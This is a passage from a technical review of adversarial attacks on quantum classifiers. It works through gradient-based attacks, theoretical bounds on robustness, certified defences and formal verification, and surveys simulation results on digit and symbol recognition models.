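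The minus sign is probably a mistake, because the survey describes untargeted attacks as maximising the loss and uses a plus sign in its formulas for FGSM and for PGD on a substitute model. The printed step would be correct if ℓ were the loss on a chosen wrong label. Anyone implementing an untargeted attack can check for this mistake by confirming that the loss rises after a small step.

### Targeted attacks change the label and the sign

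A targeted attack uses the loss on the chosen wrong label and subtracts each step from the input, as *Defending Quantum Classifiers against Adversarial Perturbations through Quantum Autoencoders* (2026) describes for FGSM. The rest of the algorithm, including the rescaling and projection, stays the same.

If the attacker wants the model to output C, the relevant loss is −ln 0.15 ≈ 1.90, with gradient (1.400, 1.200, −4.389). Subtracting the signs gives

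(0.700 − ε, 0.600 − ε, 0.387 + ε).

C overtakes B at ε ≈ 0.106 and A at ε ≈ 0.156. The model outputs A until the second crossing, since A and B fall together. At ε = 0.10, the untargeted attack has already succeeded, while the attack aimed at C hasn't caused any error. BIM with steps of 0.01 needs 17 steps to reach C, compared with five for the untargeted attack.

The difference comes from the choice of target. Targeted FGSM with target B gives (0.700 − ε, 0.600 + ε, 0.387 − ε) and crosses the decision boundary at ε = 0.05, as the untargeted attack does.

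Both changes are necessary. Changing only the label would raise the loss on C and push the input away from C, while changing only the sign would make A more probable.

### Maximising the loss is not the shortest path

Replacing the amplitudes of A and B with their average, 0.650, leaving C's at 0.387, and then rescaling gives the nearest state at which A and B tie. Its infidelity with the original state is half the squared gap between the original amplitudes of A and B, (0.700 − 0.600)²/2 = 0.005, so no change with a smaller infidelity can cause an error.

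The same calculation for A and C gives an infidelity of 0.049, but the model still predicts B, because A and C both have an amplitude of 0.544 and B remains at 0.600. The attacker has to bring C level with both A and B, and the nearest point where this happens gives each class a probability of 1/3. Its infidelity is 0.051, about ten times the minimum for an untargeted attack.

An attacker who follows the loss gradient in very small steps does not take the shortest path to the decision boundary. The untargeted loss depends only on the probability of A, so following its gradient lowers A and raises B and C in proportion to their current amplitudes, which keeps the ratio of B to C constant. The path reaches the boundary at (0.643, 0.643, 0.415), with an infidelity of about 0.0059. It starts about 23 degrees away from the direction of the nearest tie because part of the change raises C, which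 does not help B overtake A.

The crossing points are:

| Attack | Output just past the crossing | Infidelity at the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest path to any error | B | 0.0050 |
| Untargeted, following the loss gradient continuously | B | 0.0059 |
| Untargeted FGSM, ε = 0.05 | B | 0.0070 |
| Shortest path to C | C | 0.051 |
| Targeted at C, following the loss gradient continuously | C | 0.062 |
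| Targeted FGSM, ε ≈ 0.156 | C | 0.067 |

FGSM takes a longer path than following the continuous gradient because it uses only the gradient's signs. It raises B and C by equal amounts, although the gradient for B is larger.

With an infidelity budget of 0.0055, the state with the highest possible loss, 0.877, has probabilities of about 0.416, 0.412 and 0.172, so the model still outputs A. Another state within the same budget has a lower loss, 0.864, but its probabilities are 0.421, 0.428 and 0.151, so the model outputs B. An attacker who maximised the loss exactly would therefore wrongly conclude that no error was possible within the budget. This happens only for budgets between 0.0050 and 0.0059, so maximising the loss is only a small disadvantage here.

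The margin objective removes the problem in this example. The margin of B over A is ln x_B² − ln x_A², which doesn't depend on C. FGSM on the margin lowers A, raises B and leaves C unchanged, so at ε = 0.05 it reaches exactly the nearest tie. This is partly luck, because if the circuit mixed the amplitudes, the sign step would not generally follow the shortest path, even for the margin.

### Additive and functional perturbations

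The attacks described so far are additive, meaning that the attacker can change each amplitude separately. With eight qubits, the attacker can adjust 256 amplitudes. Making such a change on a quantum device after encoding would require a complicated and very precise operation on all the qubits at once.

Lu and colleagues also study functional attacks, in which the attacker applies a small rotation to each qubit. Three angles describe any rotation of one qubit, so eight qubits have only 24 adjustable numbers. FGSM then takes the gradient with respect to the rotation angles ω and sets each angle to

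ω = ε · sign(∂L/∂ω).

The rotations produce a valid state automatically, so there is no need to rescale it.

In the three-amplitude example, A, B and C are the outcomes 00, 01 and 10. Rotating the second qubit mixes A with B, and C with the unused outcome 11. A and B tie once the amplitudes have turned by 4.4 degrees, at an infidelity of 0.0059. The shortest additive change has a lower infidelity, 0.0050, because the rotation also moves some of C's amplitude into the unused outcome.

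Reaching C by rotating only the first qubit requires a rotation of 16.9 degrees and gives an infidelity of 0.085, compared with a minimum of 0.051. For this pair of rotations, the restriction increases infidelity more for the targeted attack than for the untargeted one, but this may not hold for other states or for rotations of both qubits together.

In simulation, Lu and colleagues found that the restriction weakened untargeted attacks on a classifier for the digits 1 and 9. Five additive BIM steps reduced accuracy to zero with average fidelity above 0.73. Six functional steps left accuracy at about 14%, even though average fidelity had fallen to 0.2.

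*Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Quantum Classifiers* (2024) shows that a functional attack that acts on only a few qubits also needs the circuit to be scrambling, meaning that it spreads local information across many qubits. Otherwise the change may barely affect the qubits that determine the class.

### Computing gradients in a simulator

Simulated attacks usually rely on automatic differentiation. The program records each operation as it computes the loss, then goes backwards through the record, multiplying derivatives. In the example, the loss changes by −1/0.49 = −2.041 per unit of A's probability, and that probability changes by 2 × 0.700 = 1.400 per unit of A's amplitude. The product is −2.857, and adding 1.400 for the rescaling gives −1.457, as before. One backward pass gives the derivative for every amplitude, to the precision of the computer's arithmetic.

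A backward pass takes only a few times as much computation as the prediction, but simulating the circuit becomes computationally demanding as the circuit grows. In *Modeling Quantum Neural Network Gradient With Reinforcement Learning*, Luu, Luu and colleagues (2026) measured about 6.2 gigabytes of memory use when computing training gradients at 20 qubits by backpropagation, which stores the state after every layer. Adjoint differentiation uses less memory by reconstructing the earlier states during the backward pass.

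### Measuring gradients on a device

On a quantum processor, the attacker has to estimate gradients from measurements. If a pixel enters the circuit as a rotation angle, the parameter-shift rule applies to it as it does to a trained angle. If the pixel enters several times, the attacker shifts each rotation separately, multiplies each result by the weight that turns the pixel value into that angle, and adds the products. For the 768 rotations in Wendlinger and Tscharke's model, one full gradient would take 1,536 different circuits, each run many times. The Mask-FGSM variant needs fewer circuits because it perturbs only selected input components.

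The parameter-shift rule gives exact derivatives of probabilities and other measured averages, but not of the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. Suppose that probability is cos²(θ/2), which is 0.75 when θ is 60 degrees. Shifting θ up and down by 90 degrees gives probabilities of 0.067 and 0.933, and half their difference is −0.433, the correct derivative of the probability. Dividing this by −0.75 gives the derivative of the loss, 0.577. Applying the rule directly to the loss gives 1.317, more than twice the true value.

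Lu and colleagues state the rule for the loss itself and call it exact, and Razavi-Far and colleagues repeat that form in their survey. The survey also says that Lu and colleagues used the rule for their quantum version of FGSM, but Lu and colleagues report using automatic differentiation for the additive attacks, so the error in the formula does not affect those results.

With amplitude encoding the inputs aren't angles, but each probability is a quadratic form, which allows another exact method. The attacker evaluates x†M⁽ᶜ⁾x once with 1 added to an amplitude and once with 1 subtracted from it, then takes half the difference. For A in the example, this gives (1.7² − 0.3²)/2 = 1.4, the correct derivative of x_A². Neither shifted list is a valid state, so the attacker would rescale each one before preparing it, then multiply the measured probability by the list's original squared length.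 A 256-pixel digit would need 512 states for each gradient.

A targeted attack needs no more circuits per gradient than an untargeted one. Each run returns an outcome that belongs to some class, so the same runs provide the derivatives of all the class probabilities. The attacker can use these to compute the loss gradient for the correct label or for any target label.

### When gradients are too noisy

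Li, Thapa and colleagues (2026), in *When cheap gradients fail*, analyse attacks made with a limited number of measurements. They assume that the boundary is locally flat and that the exact gradient points straight at it. If the boundary is at distance l, a step of length ε succeeds as long as measurement noise turns it by no more than arccos(l/ε). A step 25% longer than l can be off by 37 degrees, while one that is 1% longer can be off by only 8 degrees.

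Under the same budget, noise should therefore hinder an attack aimed at a distant class more than one that accepts the nearest wrong class. Li and colleagues report the model's remaining accuracy but not how often attacks reach a chosen target class, so their experiments don't test this.

The expected misalignment depends on the number of inputs d, the number of measurements per input s, the noise variance σ² of a single measurement and the length of the true gradient g. When the noise is small, the average cosine of the angle is approximately

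1 − (d − 1)σ² / (2s|g|²).

More inputs or a smaller gradient therefore require more measurements. In simulations with 16 to 784 inputs, Li and colleagues found that the total number of measurements needed to keep a single-step attack equally effective grew roughly as the cube of the number of inputs. They estimate that altering one 784-pixel image of a digit to attack a ten-qubit model would take about 500 million circuit runs, or roughly 15 hours at 100 microseconds per run.

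They also measured gradients on an IBM processor for a four-qubit model with 12 inputs, used them to attack 100 images, and evaluated the altered images in a noiseless simulation. The attack reduced accuracy to 42% with two measurements per input and to 14% with 2,048, compared with 10% for an attack with exact gradients. More measurements therefore restored most of the strength that the attack lost to finite measurement.

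This protects a model only if the attacker can't simulate it. Li and colleagues tested circuits with at most ten qubits, and they acknowledge that a white-box attacker would use backpropagation on them. For larger circuits, the result suggests that gradient attacks will require a lot of resources, not that decision boundaries will be further from the inputs.

### Flat regions

An exact gradient can also be useless. If the example began at (1, 0, 0), the model would give A a probability of 1 and the loss would be at its minimum. Every component of the untargeted gradient would be zero, so neither FGSM nor BIM would change the state, however large ε was. PGD with a random start would avoid this, because almost any small change to the state makes the gradient nonzero.

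A more widespread problem is the barren plateau, a region in which gradients shrink exponentially as the number of qubits grows. Luu and colleagues found that the variance of a gradient with respect to the trained angles fell by a factor of 10 to 100 over the circuits they tested. Li and colleagues saw a similar decline in the gradient with respect to the input. On MNIST, the length of that gradient fell by a factor of about 17 as the number of inputs rose from 16 to 784.

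A plateau, where gradients are very small, is a much better defence against an attacker who has to measure gradients than against one who can compute them. FGSM uses only the sign of each derivative, so with exact gradients it takes the same step whether a derivative is 0.1 or 0.000001. When gradients are measured on a device, noise can easily reverse the sign of the smaller derivative.

In *Enhancing Quantum Adversarial Robustness by Randomized Encodings* (2022), Gong, Yuan and colleagues propose deliberately creating a plateau. The sender applies a secret random circuit to the state, and the receiver reverses it before classification. An attacker who intercepts the state before the receiver reverses the circuit has to alter it without knowing which circuit was used. Gong and colleagues prove that the gradients for the attacker's circuit then shrink exponentially with the number of qubits,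 whatever the structure of the attacker's circuit. The protection depends on secrecy, since someone who knew the random circuit could undo it, change the state and apply the circuit again. The method also does not protect against someone who alters the image before the sender encodes it.

### Local maxima and small budgets

A gradient search can stop at a false maximum, where every small change lowers the loss but a larger one would raise it. The untargeted loss has no false maxima for an amplitude-encoded state with no perturbation budget. Because the correct class's probability is a quadratic form in the state, every local maximum of the loss gives that class the lowest probability the circuit allows. A budget can create false maxima at its edge, and so can limits on pixel values. Models that use pixels as rotation angles can have false maxima even without a budget, because sines and cosines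 rise and fall repeatedly.

Li and colleagues found some evidence of shallow traps with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a misclassification while penalising large changes. In three of four model sizes, a moderate amount of measurement noise made the attack slightly stronger than exact gradients did, by at most 0.9 percentage points. They attribute this to the noise helping the search escape poor local solutions.

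If the budget is too small to reach a decision boundary, no search can succeed. In the three-amplitude example, an infidelity budget of 0.004 rules out every error. A budget of 0.02 allows B but not C, so an untargeted attack can succeed while every attack aimed at C must fail. After a failed attack, repeating the search from several starting points, or with the margin instead of the loss, may find an error the first attack missed. Only a proof, such as a robustness bound, can establish that no error exists within the budget.

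## Theory: how small a successful perturbation can be

Theorems about the smallest successful perturbation are of two kinds. One kind proves that most inputs lie within a certain distance of a misclassified input, and the other proves that a given input has no misclassified input within a certain distance.

### Most random states are close to an error

Liu and Wittek (2019) prove in *Vulnerability of quantum classification to adversarial perturbations* that the distance from a typical random state to the nearest misclassified state shrinks as the dimension d grows. Here d is the number of amplitudes, which is 2ⁿ for n qubits.

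The proof uses a geometric fact called concentration of measure. The band within 10 degrees of the equator covers about 17% of the surface of a globe, but almost all of the surface of a sphere in 1,000 dimensions. More generally, if a region fills half of such a high-dimensional space, nearly every point lies in it or just outside it.

Liu and Wittek treat each input as the result of applying a random quantum operation to a fixed starting state. They measure the distance between two operations by the square root of the summed squared differences between their matrix entries. Let μ be the share of inputs that the model misclassifies. The argument has three steps:

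1. If a set fills at least half of the space, the points further than ε from it fill at most √2 · exp(−ε²d/4).
2. The error set usually fills less than half. Expand it by a distance ε₁, chosen so that √2 · exp(−ε₁²d/4) = μ. The expanded set must fill at least half of the space. Otherwise the points outside it would fill more than half, and step 1 would put some errors within ε₁ of them, which contradicts the expansion.
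3. Expand the set again by ε₂. By step 1, the points still outside fill at most γ = √2 · exp(−ε₂²d/4).

All but a share γ of the inputs therefore lie within

ε₁ + ε₂ = (2/√d) · [√ln(√2/μ) + √ln(√2/γ)]

of an error. Liao, Convy and colleagues (2020), in *Robust in Practice*, give the bound in this form. Liu and Wittek print ε² < (4/d) · ln(2/(μγ)), which omits the cross term from squaring ε₁ + ε₂. The omission changes ε² by at most a factor of two and doesn't affect how it depends on d.

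If a model misclassifies 1% of all states, 99% of random inputs have a misclassified state within a distance of 8.9/√d, where d is the dimension of the state space. This distance is 0.28 for 10 qubits and 0.009 for 20. The infidelity between the input and the nearest misclassified state is at most the square of this distance, so it falls at least as fast as 1/d.

Liu and Wittek state a faster rate for fidelity, 1/d², but one inequality in their derivation is reversed. A direct calculation supports 1/d. In a noiseless two-class model that assigns half of the measurement outcomes to each class, the two class probabilities for a random state typically differ by about 1/√d. Closing that gap takes an infidelity of about 1/(4d), or 0.0002 for 10 qubits. The rate affects their estimate of how many measurements a user needs to check states prepared by an untrusted party. They estimate d⁴ or more,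 while a rate of 1/d gives d², which is still exponential in the number of qubits.

The theorem assumes that the inputs are uniformly random over all states and that the model misclassifies a share of them that doesn't shrink to zero as d grows. Liu and Wittek argue that a classifier trained on examples almost always makes some errors.

The theorem also doesn't determine which wrong class results, because the error set contains every misclassified state. The same proof works for a chosen class t if one replaces the error set with all the states that the model assigns to t. If t fills a quarter of the state space, nearly every random state is close to a state labelled t. Targeted attacks on random inputs therefore also need only exponentially small changes, unless t fills a vanishing share of the space. Both results are upper limits on the change needed, so comparing them doesn't show how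 much harder a targeted attack is.

### Images fill a tiny part of the state space

Liao and colleagues object that real inputs aren't random states. Angle encoding maps a single pixel to a state on part of one circle, while all the states of a qubit form a sphere. The states that encode images make up a set of measure zero in the full space, so a result about nearly all states need not hold for any image.

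The paper illustrates the problem using a model that distinguishes images of 0 and 1. If the model has a third class for everything that isn't a digit, that class fills the whole space except a set of measure zero, and the theorem gives no limit. If the model instead divides the whole space between 0 and 1, the theorem applies, but it describes how vulnerable random states are, not digits.

Liao and colleagues then assume that the images come from a smooth function of normally distributed random numbers, as in many image generators. These random numbers also show concentration of measure, and the smooth function preserves some of it in the images. With angle encoding and one qubit per pixel, the resulting limit on robustness falls only as 1/√n in the trace norm. The trace norm of the difference between two pure states is twice the square root of their infidelity, so the limit on infidelity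 falls as 1/n. Going from 10 to 40 qubits divides that limit by 4, compared with about a billion for random states.

This is still an upper limit on robustness, so it doesn't prove that image classifiers are robust. It only means that the proof that they must become exponentially fragile no longer applies. The rate also depends on the generator staying equally smooth as the number of pixels grows.

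The limit becomes stricter with at least five equally likely classes, because more classes create more decision boundaries. The extra boundaries make it easier to change the prediction to some other class, but they may not border the class that a targeted attacker wants.

Liao and colleagues also propose a defence in which the receiver measures each qubit separately, finds the image whose encoding best fits the results, and classifies that image. This provably limits what an attacker gains from using states that don't encode any image, but the guarantee is weak. If a successful attack on a ten-qubit input needs a trace-norm change of 0.5 when the attacker can only use encoded images, the guarantee rules out attacks with other states only for changes up to about 0.003.

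### A certified lower bound

Guan, Fang and Ying (2020), in *Robustness Verification of Quantum Classifiers*, prove a guarantee for individual inputs. If p₁ and p₂ are the two highest class probabilities, no change can alter the prediction while its infidelity is below

½(√p₁ − √p₂)².

The proof starts from the fact that no quantum operation or measurement can reduce the fidelity between two states. Let pₖ be the class probabilities for the original state and qₖ those for the altered one. The fidelity F between the two inputs then satisfies

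√F ≤ Σₖ √(pₖqₖ).

To change the prediction, qⱼ must be at least q₁ for some other class j. Under this constraint, the sum on the right is largest when q₁ = qⱼ and the other classes keep their relative proportions. Substituting these values gives F ≤ 1 − ½(√p₁ − √pⱼ)². The runner-up gives the largest value of this bound because its probability is closest to p₁, so that value limits F for any change of prediction.

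In the three-amplitude example, the square roots of the probabilities are 0.700, 0.600 and 0.387. The bound is 0.100²/2 = 0.005, which equals the distance to the nearest error. The two match because, in a noiseless circuit, an attacker who can prepare any state can always reach the tie by rescaling the parts of the state that lead to each class. An attacker who can only edit pixels may need a larger change.

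The bound depends strongly on the model's confidence. In a two-class model, a probability of 0.9 for the correct class guarantees robustness up to an infidelity of 0.2, but a probability of 0.6 guarantees it only up to 0.01.

In *Optimal Provable Robustness of Quantum Classification via Quantum Hypothesis Testing*, Weber, Liu and colleagues (2020) derive the same two-class bound by treating the classifier as a test for distinguishing the original state from the altered one. If even the best possible test would do badly, the classifier must give both states the same label. They also prove that the two-class bound is tight, meaning that for any altered state beyond it, some classifier with the same probabilities on the original input changes its prediction. With more classes, their formula can be more conservative, and it gives 0.0043 in the three-amplitude example.

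The bound of Guan and colleagues depends only on the class probabilities, so a user can compute it without knowing the circuit. These must be the probabilities of measurement outcomes, so softmax scores like those in Wendlinger and Tscharke's model don't qualify. Sampling error also affects the result. With 256 runs, the probabilities 0.49 and 0.36 each have a typical error of 0.03. If one is 0.03 too high and the other 0.03 too low, the computed bound could be 0.001 or 0.011 instead of 0.005. *Experimental robustness benchmarking of quantum neural networks on a superconducting quantum processor* reports attacks, run on 20 qubits of a 72-qubit processor, that came within about 0.003 of the bound.

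### The bound for a chosen class

Applying the formula to the third class, C, gives (0.700 − 0.387)²/2 ≈ 0.049, slightly below the true distance of 0.051. The formula only requires C to become as likely as A, but a targeted attack succeeds only if C is also more likely than B.

The proof extends to this stricter condition. To compute the bound, we take the square root of each class's probability and average the target's value with the highest one. If another class's value is above that average, we include it and average again, until no remaining value is higher. The bound is the sum of the squared differences between the included values and their final average. In the example, all three classes are included, their average is 0.562, and the bound is 0.051.

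The correction can be much larger when several classes are more probable than the target. If the class probabilities are 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, and the last class is the target, the simple formula gives 0.027 and the full calculation gives 0.040. Using the simple formula for a targeted attack is safe, but it understates the model's robustness.

### Formal verification

Formal verification aims to prove that no error exists within a given budget, or to find one. When the full circuit is known, Guan and colleagues compute the exact distance to the nearest error by semidefinite programming, a kind of optimisation in which a solver can find the global minimum. This works because quantum circuits and measurements act linearly on states written as matrices. Classical neural networks are nonlinear, which makes exact verification much harder.

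The method solves one problem for each wrong class and keeps the smallest answer. Each problem requires the wrong class to match only the correct one. *Verifying Adversarial Robustness in Quantum Machine Learning* (Guan and Ying, 2026) states the problem the same way. The smallest answer is correct for untargeted attacks, but the separate answers aren't exact distances for targeted attacks. For C in the three-amplitude example, the method would return 0.049. Requiring the target to match every other class would give the targeted distance, and the problem would remain a semidefinite program.

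The main obstacle is the amount of computation, which in the worst case grows as the 6.5th power of the number of amplitudes, so each additional qubit multiplies it by about 90. Guan and colleagues therefore compute the quick lower bound first and run the exact method only on inputs that the bound can't certify.

They tested this on four two-class models. For an eight-qubit model that distinguishes the digits 3 and 6, the lower bound certified 99.2% of 1,000 training images at an infidelity of 0.0004, and the exact method certified 99.3%. The average infidelity in the four-digit attack by Lu and colleagues was 0.06, which is 150 times as large.

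In a single-qubit test with 800 states, the lower bound left 95 states uncertified at an infidelity of 0.001. The exact method found errors for 80 of them. For a noiseless two-class circuit and pure input states, the two methods should agree, so the difference probably comes from the solver's numerical tolerance. The bound took about 0.005 seconds and the exact method 1.3 seconds. In another test, on six-qubit states, the bound took about 1.3 seconds and the exact method about 3.5 minutes.

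These semidefinite programs allow the attacker to use mixed states, which are random mixtures of pure states. If the attacker may use only pure states, the problem belongs to a class that is NP-hard in general, meaning no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. That doesn't prove this particular problem is hard. The digit test used a solver for the pure-state version.

Guan and Ying describe VeriQR, a program that implements both the quick bound and the exact method. It reads circuits in a standard format, can add simulated hardware noise, and saves the errors it finds for use in adversarial training. Work by other researchers includes *Formal Verification of Variational Quantum Circuits* (2025), which draws on methods for classical neural networks and on earlier work that tracks sets of quantum states through a circuit. *An Agentic Formalization for Certified Quantum Neural Network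 Design* (2026) develops formal proofs about which functions a quantum neural network can express, not about its robustness to attack.

### From changes to the state to changes to the pixels

A robustness guarantee for quantum states protects an image only if small changes to its pixels produce small changes in the state that encodes it. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Quantum Classifiers* examines this condition for three kinds of attack on two-class models, assuming that the attacker can edit only the classical data.

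For weak changes spread over the whole image, the paper proves that the prediction can't change as long as the quantum state changes by less, in trace norm, than the winning class's lead. This holds for any encoding and for noisy circuits. With amplitude encoding, the paper estimates that changing every pixel by up to ε changes the state by roughly ε, however many pixels there are. With angle encoding, the change in the state also grows with the square root of the number of pixels.

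The estimate for amplitude encoding is optimistic for dark images. Raising the black pixels by 0.1 in the two 16 by 16 digits considered earlier changes the state by 0.45 for the digit with 40 white pixels and by 0.89 for the one with 10. With angle encoding, raising all 256 pixels by 0.1 changes the state by about 1.9, close to the maximum of 2. The lead of the winning class can't exceed 1, so the theorem gives no guarantee in that case.

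The paper also argues that training makes the leads large. It concludes that the model will withstand state changes below 0.25 if the correct class leads by more than 0.5 on average and there are enough training examples for the size of the circuit. But the average lead can be 0.5 even if two thirds of the inputs have leads just under 0.25, so it doesn't guarantee that the model will withstand such changes on every input.

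Local attacks make large changes to a few pixels. With amplitude encoding, this usually has little effect on the state, because each pixel contributes only a small part of it. The effect is larger for images with thin strokes, where blacking out one of ten white pixels gives an infidelity of 0.1. With angle encoding, changing a single pixel can make the state perfectly distinguishable from the original. In that case, the paper's guarantee requires a circuit that doesn't spread local information across many qubits, and inputs that resemble random states. The paper acknowledges that real inputs often don't meet the second condition, and cites evidence that trained circuits tend to spread information.

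A universal perturbation is a single change that causes errors on many inputs. With angle encoding, an attacker who edits the data can only rotate each qubit separately. The paper conjectures that no such set of rotations can fool a sufficiently complex circuit on every input. It proves a related result for stricter attacks, which must exactly reverse the model's output for every state. It also proves that circuits built only from Clifford gates, a restricted set that ordinary computers can simulate efficiently, always have a universal attack made of separate single-qubit operations.

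Simulations support the conjecture. Universal attacks on models that distinguish the digits 0 and 1 became noticeably less successful once the number of layers exceeded about twice the number of qubits. But according to the paper, a model with very few layers can already do this task accurately, so the protection would require a deeper circuit than the task needs.

### One input for several classifiers, one change for several inputs

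*Universal Adversarial Examples and Perturbations for Quantum Classifiers* (Gong and Deng, 2021) extends the concentration argument to k classifiers. If at most a share γ/k of random inputs escapes the attack on each classifier, then at most a share γ escapes one or more of the attacks. In the paper's formula, the required squared distance grows only logarithmically with k. With the 1% figures used earlier, going from one classifier to eight increases the squared distance by about 21%. Like Liu and Wittek's theorem, this one assumes random inputs. It does not require the classifiers to make the same mistake.

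In simulation, Gong and Deng trained eight classifiers with different structures to distinguish the digits 1 and 9. They found an altered 1 and an altered 9 that each fooled all eight, with a fidelity of about 0.96 to the original. They also trained classifiers to recognise two phases of a chain of quantum spins, and attacked three groups of three classifiers each. At a perturbation strength of 0.18, which is a setting of their BIM attack and not an infidelity, 37% of the perturbed test states could fool all three classifiers in a group. The attacker knew all three models, and the success rate was lower when the attacker knew only one.

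Gong and Deng prove that a universal perturbation, which applies the same reversible quantum operation to every state, can't on average increase the share of random states in the error set. This is because the operation only rearranges the state space. With 95% probability, the error rate on a random sample of 1,000 states after a fixed operation would be within 4.3 percentage points of the model's usual rate. The result favours the defender, but it counts errors against the true label of the altered state, while an attacker cares about the label of the original.

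The theorem also allows attacks on a particular set of inputs. Gong and Deng trained an extra circuit layer to raise the loss on chosen samples, and found one operation that made a classifier mislabel both a 1 and a 9. The fidelity was only about 0.78, so this change was much larger than those made for individual images. On the spin states, accuracy fell quickly to about 50% and stayed there, although the loss kept rising.

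These limits apply only to reversible operations. A large enough fixed change added to the amplitudes before rescaling can force every input into one class.

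## Simulations of untargeted attacks on digit and symbol classifiers

Most measurements of how easily an attacker can fool a quantum classifier on ordinary images come from simulations, nearly all of which use untargeted attacks.

### The digit classifiers

Lu and colleagues attacked two models that classify 16-by-16-pixel images of digits, encoded as amplitudes. The two-class model has ten layers and distinguishes 1s from 9s. They trained it on 11,633 images, and it classified about 98% of 2,144 test images correctly. The four-class model has 40 layers, distinguishes 1s, 3s, 7s and 9s, and is about 92% accurate. Some attacks used 20-layer versions instead, so the results don't all come from the same circuits.

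The main attacks were white-box and additive. A five-step BIM attack with an average fidelity above 0.73 caused a 20-layer model to classify every 1 as a 9 and every 9 as a 1. This reduced its two-class accuracy to zero, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

Lu and colleagues also compared BIM with FGSM on the ten-layer and 40-layer models:

| Model | Attack | Average fidelity | Remaining accuracy |
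|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes | BIM, three steps of 0.1 | 0.923 | 15.6% |
| Two classes | FGSM, one step of 0.03 | 0.901 | 0.0% |
| Four classes | BIM, three steps of 0.1 | 0.943 | 23.7% |
| Four classes | FGSM, one step of 0.05 | 0.528 | 0.0% |

FGSM appears stronger than BIM here, but it also changed the states more, so the table doesn't show which method is better for the same amount of change. The difference is very large in the four-class case, where the fidelity was 0.528 for FGSM and 0.943 for BIM. At those fidelities, the best possible measurement could tell the original state from the altered one 84% of the time for FGSM and 62% for BIM.

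It also gives little information about which wrong digits the four-class model output. If an attack made the model output the same digit for every image, accuracy would be about 25%, close to the 23.7% under BIM, but an attack that spread its errors evenly could give the same figure. Under FGSM, the model must have output at least two different digits, because if it had labelled every image as a 9, for example, it would have classified the real 9s correctly.

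The reported fidelities may be too high. A step of 0.03 on each of 256 amplitudes has length 0.48. If the step is roughly at right angles to the image, the overlap between the original and perturbed amplitudes after rescaling is 1/√(1 + 0.48²) = 0.90. Lu and colleagues define fidelity as the square of this overlap, which would be 0.81, but they report 0.901. Their targeted FGSM attacks with the same step also give about 0.90. If they reported the unsquared overlap throughout, the 0.73 for the five-step attack would correspond to a fidelity of about 0.53. The four-class FGSM result of 0.53 doesn't fit either definition. Its step of 0.05 should give an overlap of about 0.78, and a step of 0.1 would give 0.53.

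Another set of numbers is inconsistent. For a few sample images, the two-class model gave the correct digit a probability above 78% before a BIM attack and the wrong digit 73% afterwards. Lu and colleagues report an average fidelity of 0.916. But by the inequality that Guan and colleagues use for their robustness bound, the probabilities can change this much only if the fidelity is at most 0.74. The average may cover a larger set of images. These problems make the exact fidelities unreliable, but they don't cast doubt on the misclassifications.

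The attacks also work on quantum data. Ten BIM steps of 0.05 reduced accuracy to zero for a classifier that identifies the magnetic phase of a chain of eight quantum spins.

### Restricted attacks and random noise

Functional attacks, which can only rotate each qubit separately, were weaker than additive ones with both BIM and FGSM.

A model might fail under attack simply because it is sensitive to any disturbance. To test this, Lu and colleagues applied depolarising noise to the inputs of 20-layer models. This noise leaves each qubit unchanged with probability 1 − β and otherwise applies a bit flip, a phase flip or both, chosen at random. They averaged the results over 1,000 random runs.

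Under noise, accuracy fell roughly linearly with fidelity, so the models were fairly robust even when noise changed their inputs considerably. With β = 0.1, for instance, the chance that all eight qubits escape an error is only 0.9⁸ = 0.43. Under attack, by contrast, accuracy dropped sharply as soon as the fidelity began to fall.

The comparison isn't exact, because depolarising noise produces a random mixture of states while an additive attack produces one definite state. A closer control would change each amplitude by the same amount as FGSM but choose the signs at random.

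### Deeper circuits

Lu and colleagues found that circuits with more layers were more robust. They trained models of different depths with the same settings and attacked each with one to four BIM steps of size 0.1. For a given number of steps, deeper models kept higher accuracy in both two-class and four-class tasks. Their explanation, taken from research on classical networks, is that a model needs a more complicated decision boundary to classify attacked images correctly, and a larger model can represent one.

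*Defending Quantum Classifiers against Adversarial Perturbations through Quantum Autoencoders* contains similar evidence for all ten digits. Its classifiers use ten qubits and images of 32 by 32 pixels. Their accuracy under attack, with each pixel allowed to change by up to 0.1, was:

| Layers | Clean images | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 81.2% | 18.2% | 16.9% |
| 200 | 84.0% | 28.8% | 27.5% |
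| 300 | 85.5% | 33.0% | 31.5% |

The deepest circuit gained about four percentage points on clean images and about 15 under attack. The benefit disappeared with larger changes, and at a limit of 0.3 all three models had accuracies of about 0.1% or less. PGD was only slightly stronger than FGSM, so recomputing the gradient made little difference on these models.

### Which symbol replaces which

The digit results include accuracies but not which incorrect classes the classifiers predicted. Wendlinger and Tscharke show both in a small worked example for PennyLane, a software library for quantum machine learning. They published the example in 2024 and updated it in 2026. They trained its classifier on only 200 images to distinguish the symbols −, +, ⊢ and ⊣.

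Their ten-step PGD attack, with a budget of 0.1 per pixel, reduced accuracy on the training images to about 0.1, well below the 0.25 expected from guessing. Wendlinger and Tscharke display one image of each symbol, and the attack changed the model's output on all four:

- − became +
- \+ became ⊢
- ⊢ became +
- ⊣ became +

Three of the four symbols became a plus sign, although the attacker set no target, probably because plus is the nearest wrong class for all three. Adding a vertical bar to − produces +, and so does adding the missing half-bar to ⊢ or ⊣. Turning ⊢ into ⊣ would require removing one half-bar and adding another. For an image of a plus, the smallest change is to remove half of the horizontal bar, which gives ⊢ or ⊣.

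If an attacker had chosen the plus as the target, the untargeted attack would have hit it on all three eligible images. Three images are too few to estimate a rate, but a high hit rate for the plus in a targeted attack would be weak evidence of control over this model's output. Turning ⊢ into ⊣ would be a much better test.

### Perturbation patterns and encodings

The example is based on a larger study by Wendlinger, Tscharke and Debus (2024), *A Comparative Analysis of Adversarial Robustness for Quantum and Classical Machine Learning*. They designed the symbols so that people could judge whether an attack changes meaningful parts of an image. The full dataset has 1,000 training images and 200 test images, with random blurring, bar thicknesses and rotations of up to 10 degrees.

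They trained four models:

- a quantum model of the same design as the PennyLane one, known as a re-upload model because each pixel enters the circuit more than once
- a quantum model with amplitude encoding
- a small convolutional network, a standard classical model for images
- a "Fourier network", a classical model built from sines and cosines that approximates the re-upload model

All four models classified clean images almost perfectly. Wendlinger and colleagues then attacked 100 images per model using PGD with pixel limits of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. Accuracy fell sharply for every model, though the convolutional network remained relatively accurate at 0.1. They suggest this may be because it has only about 1,000 parameters.

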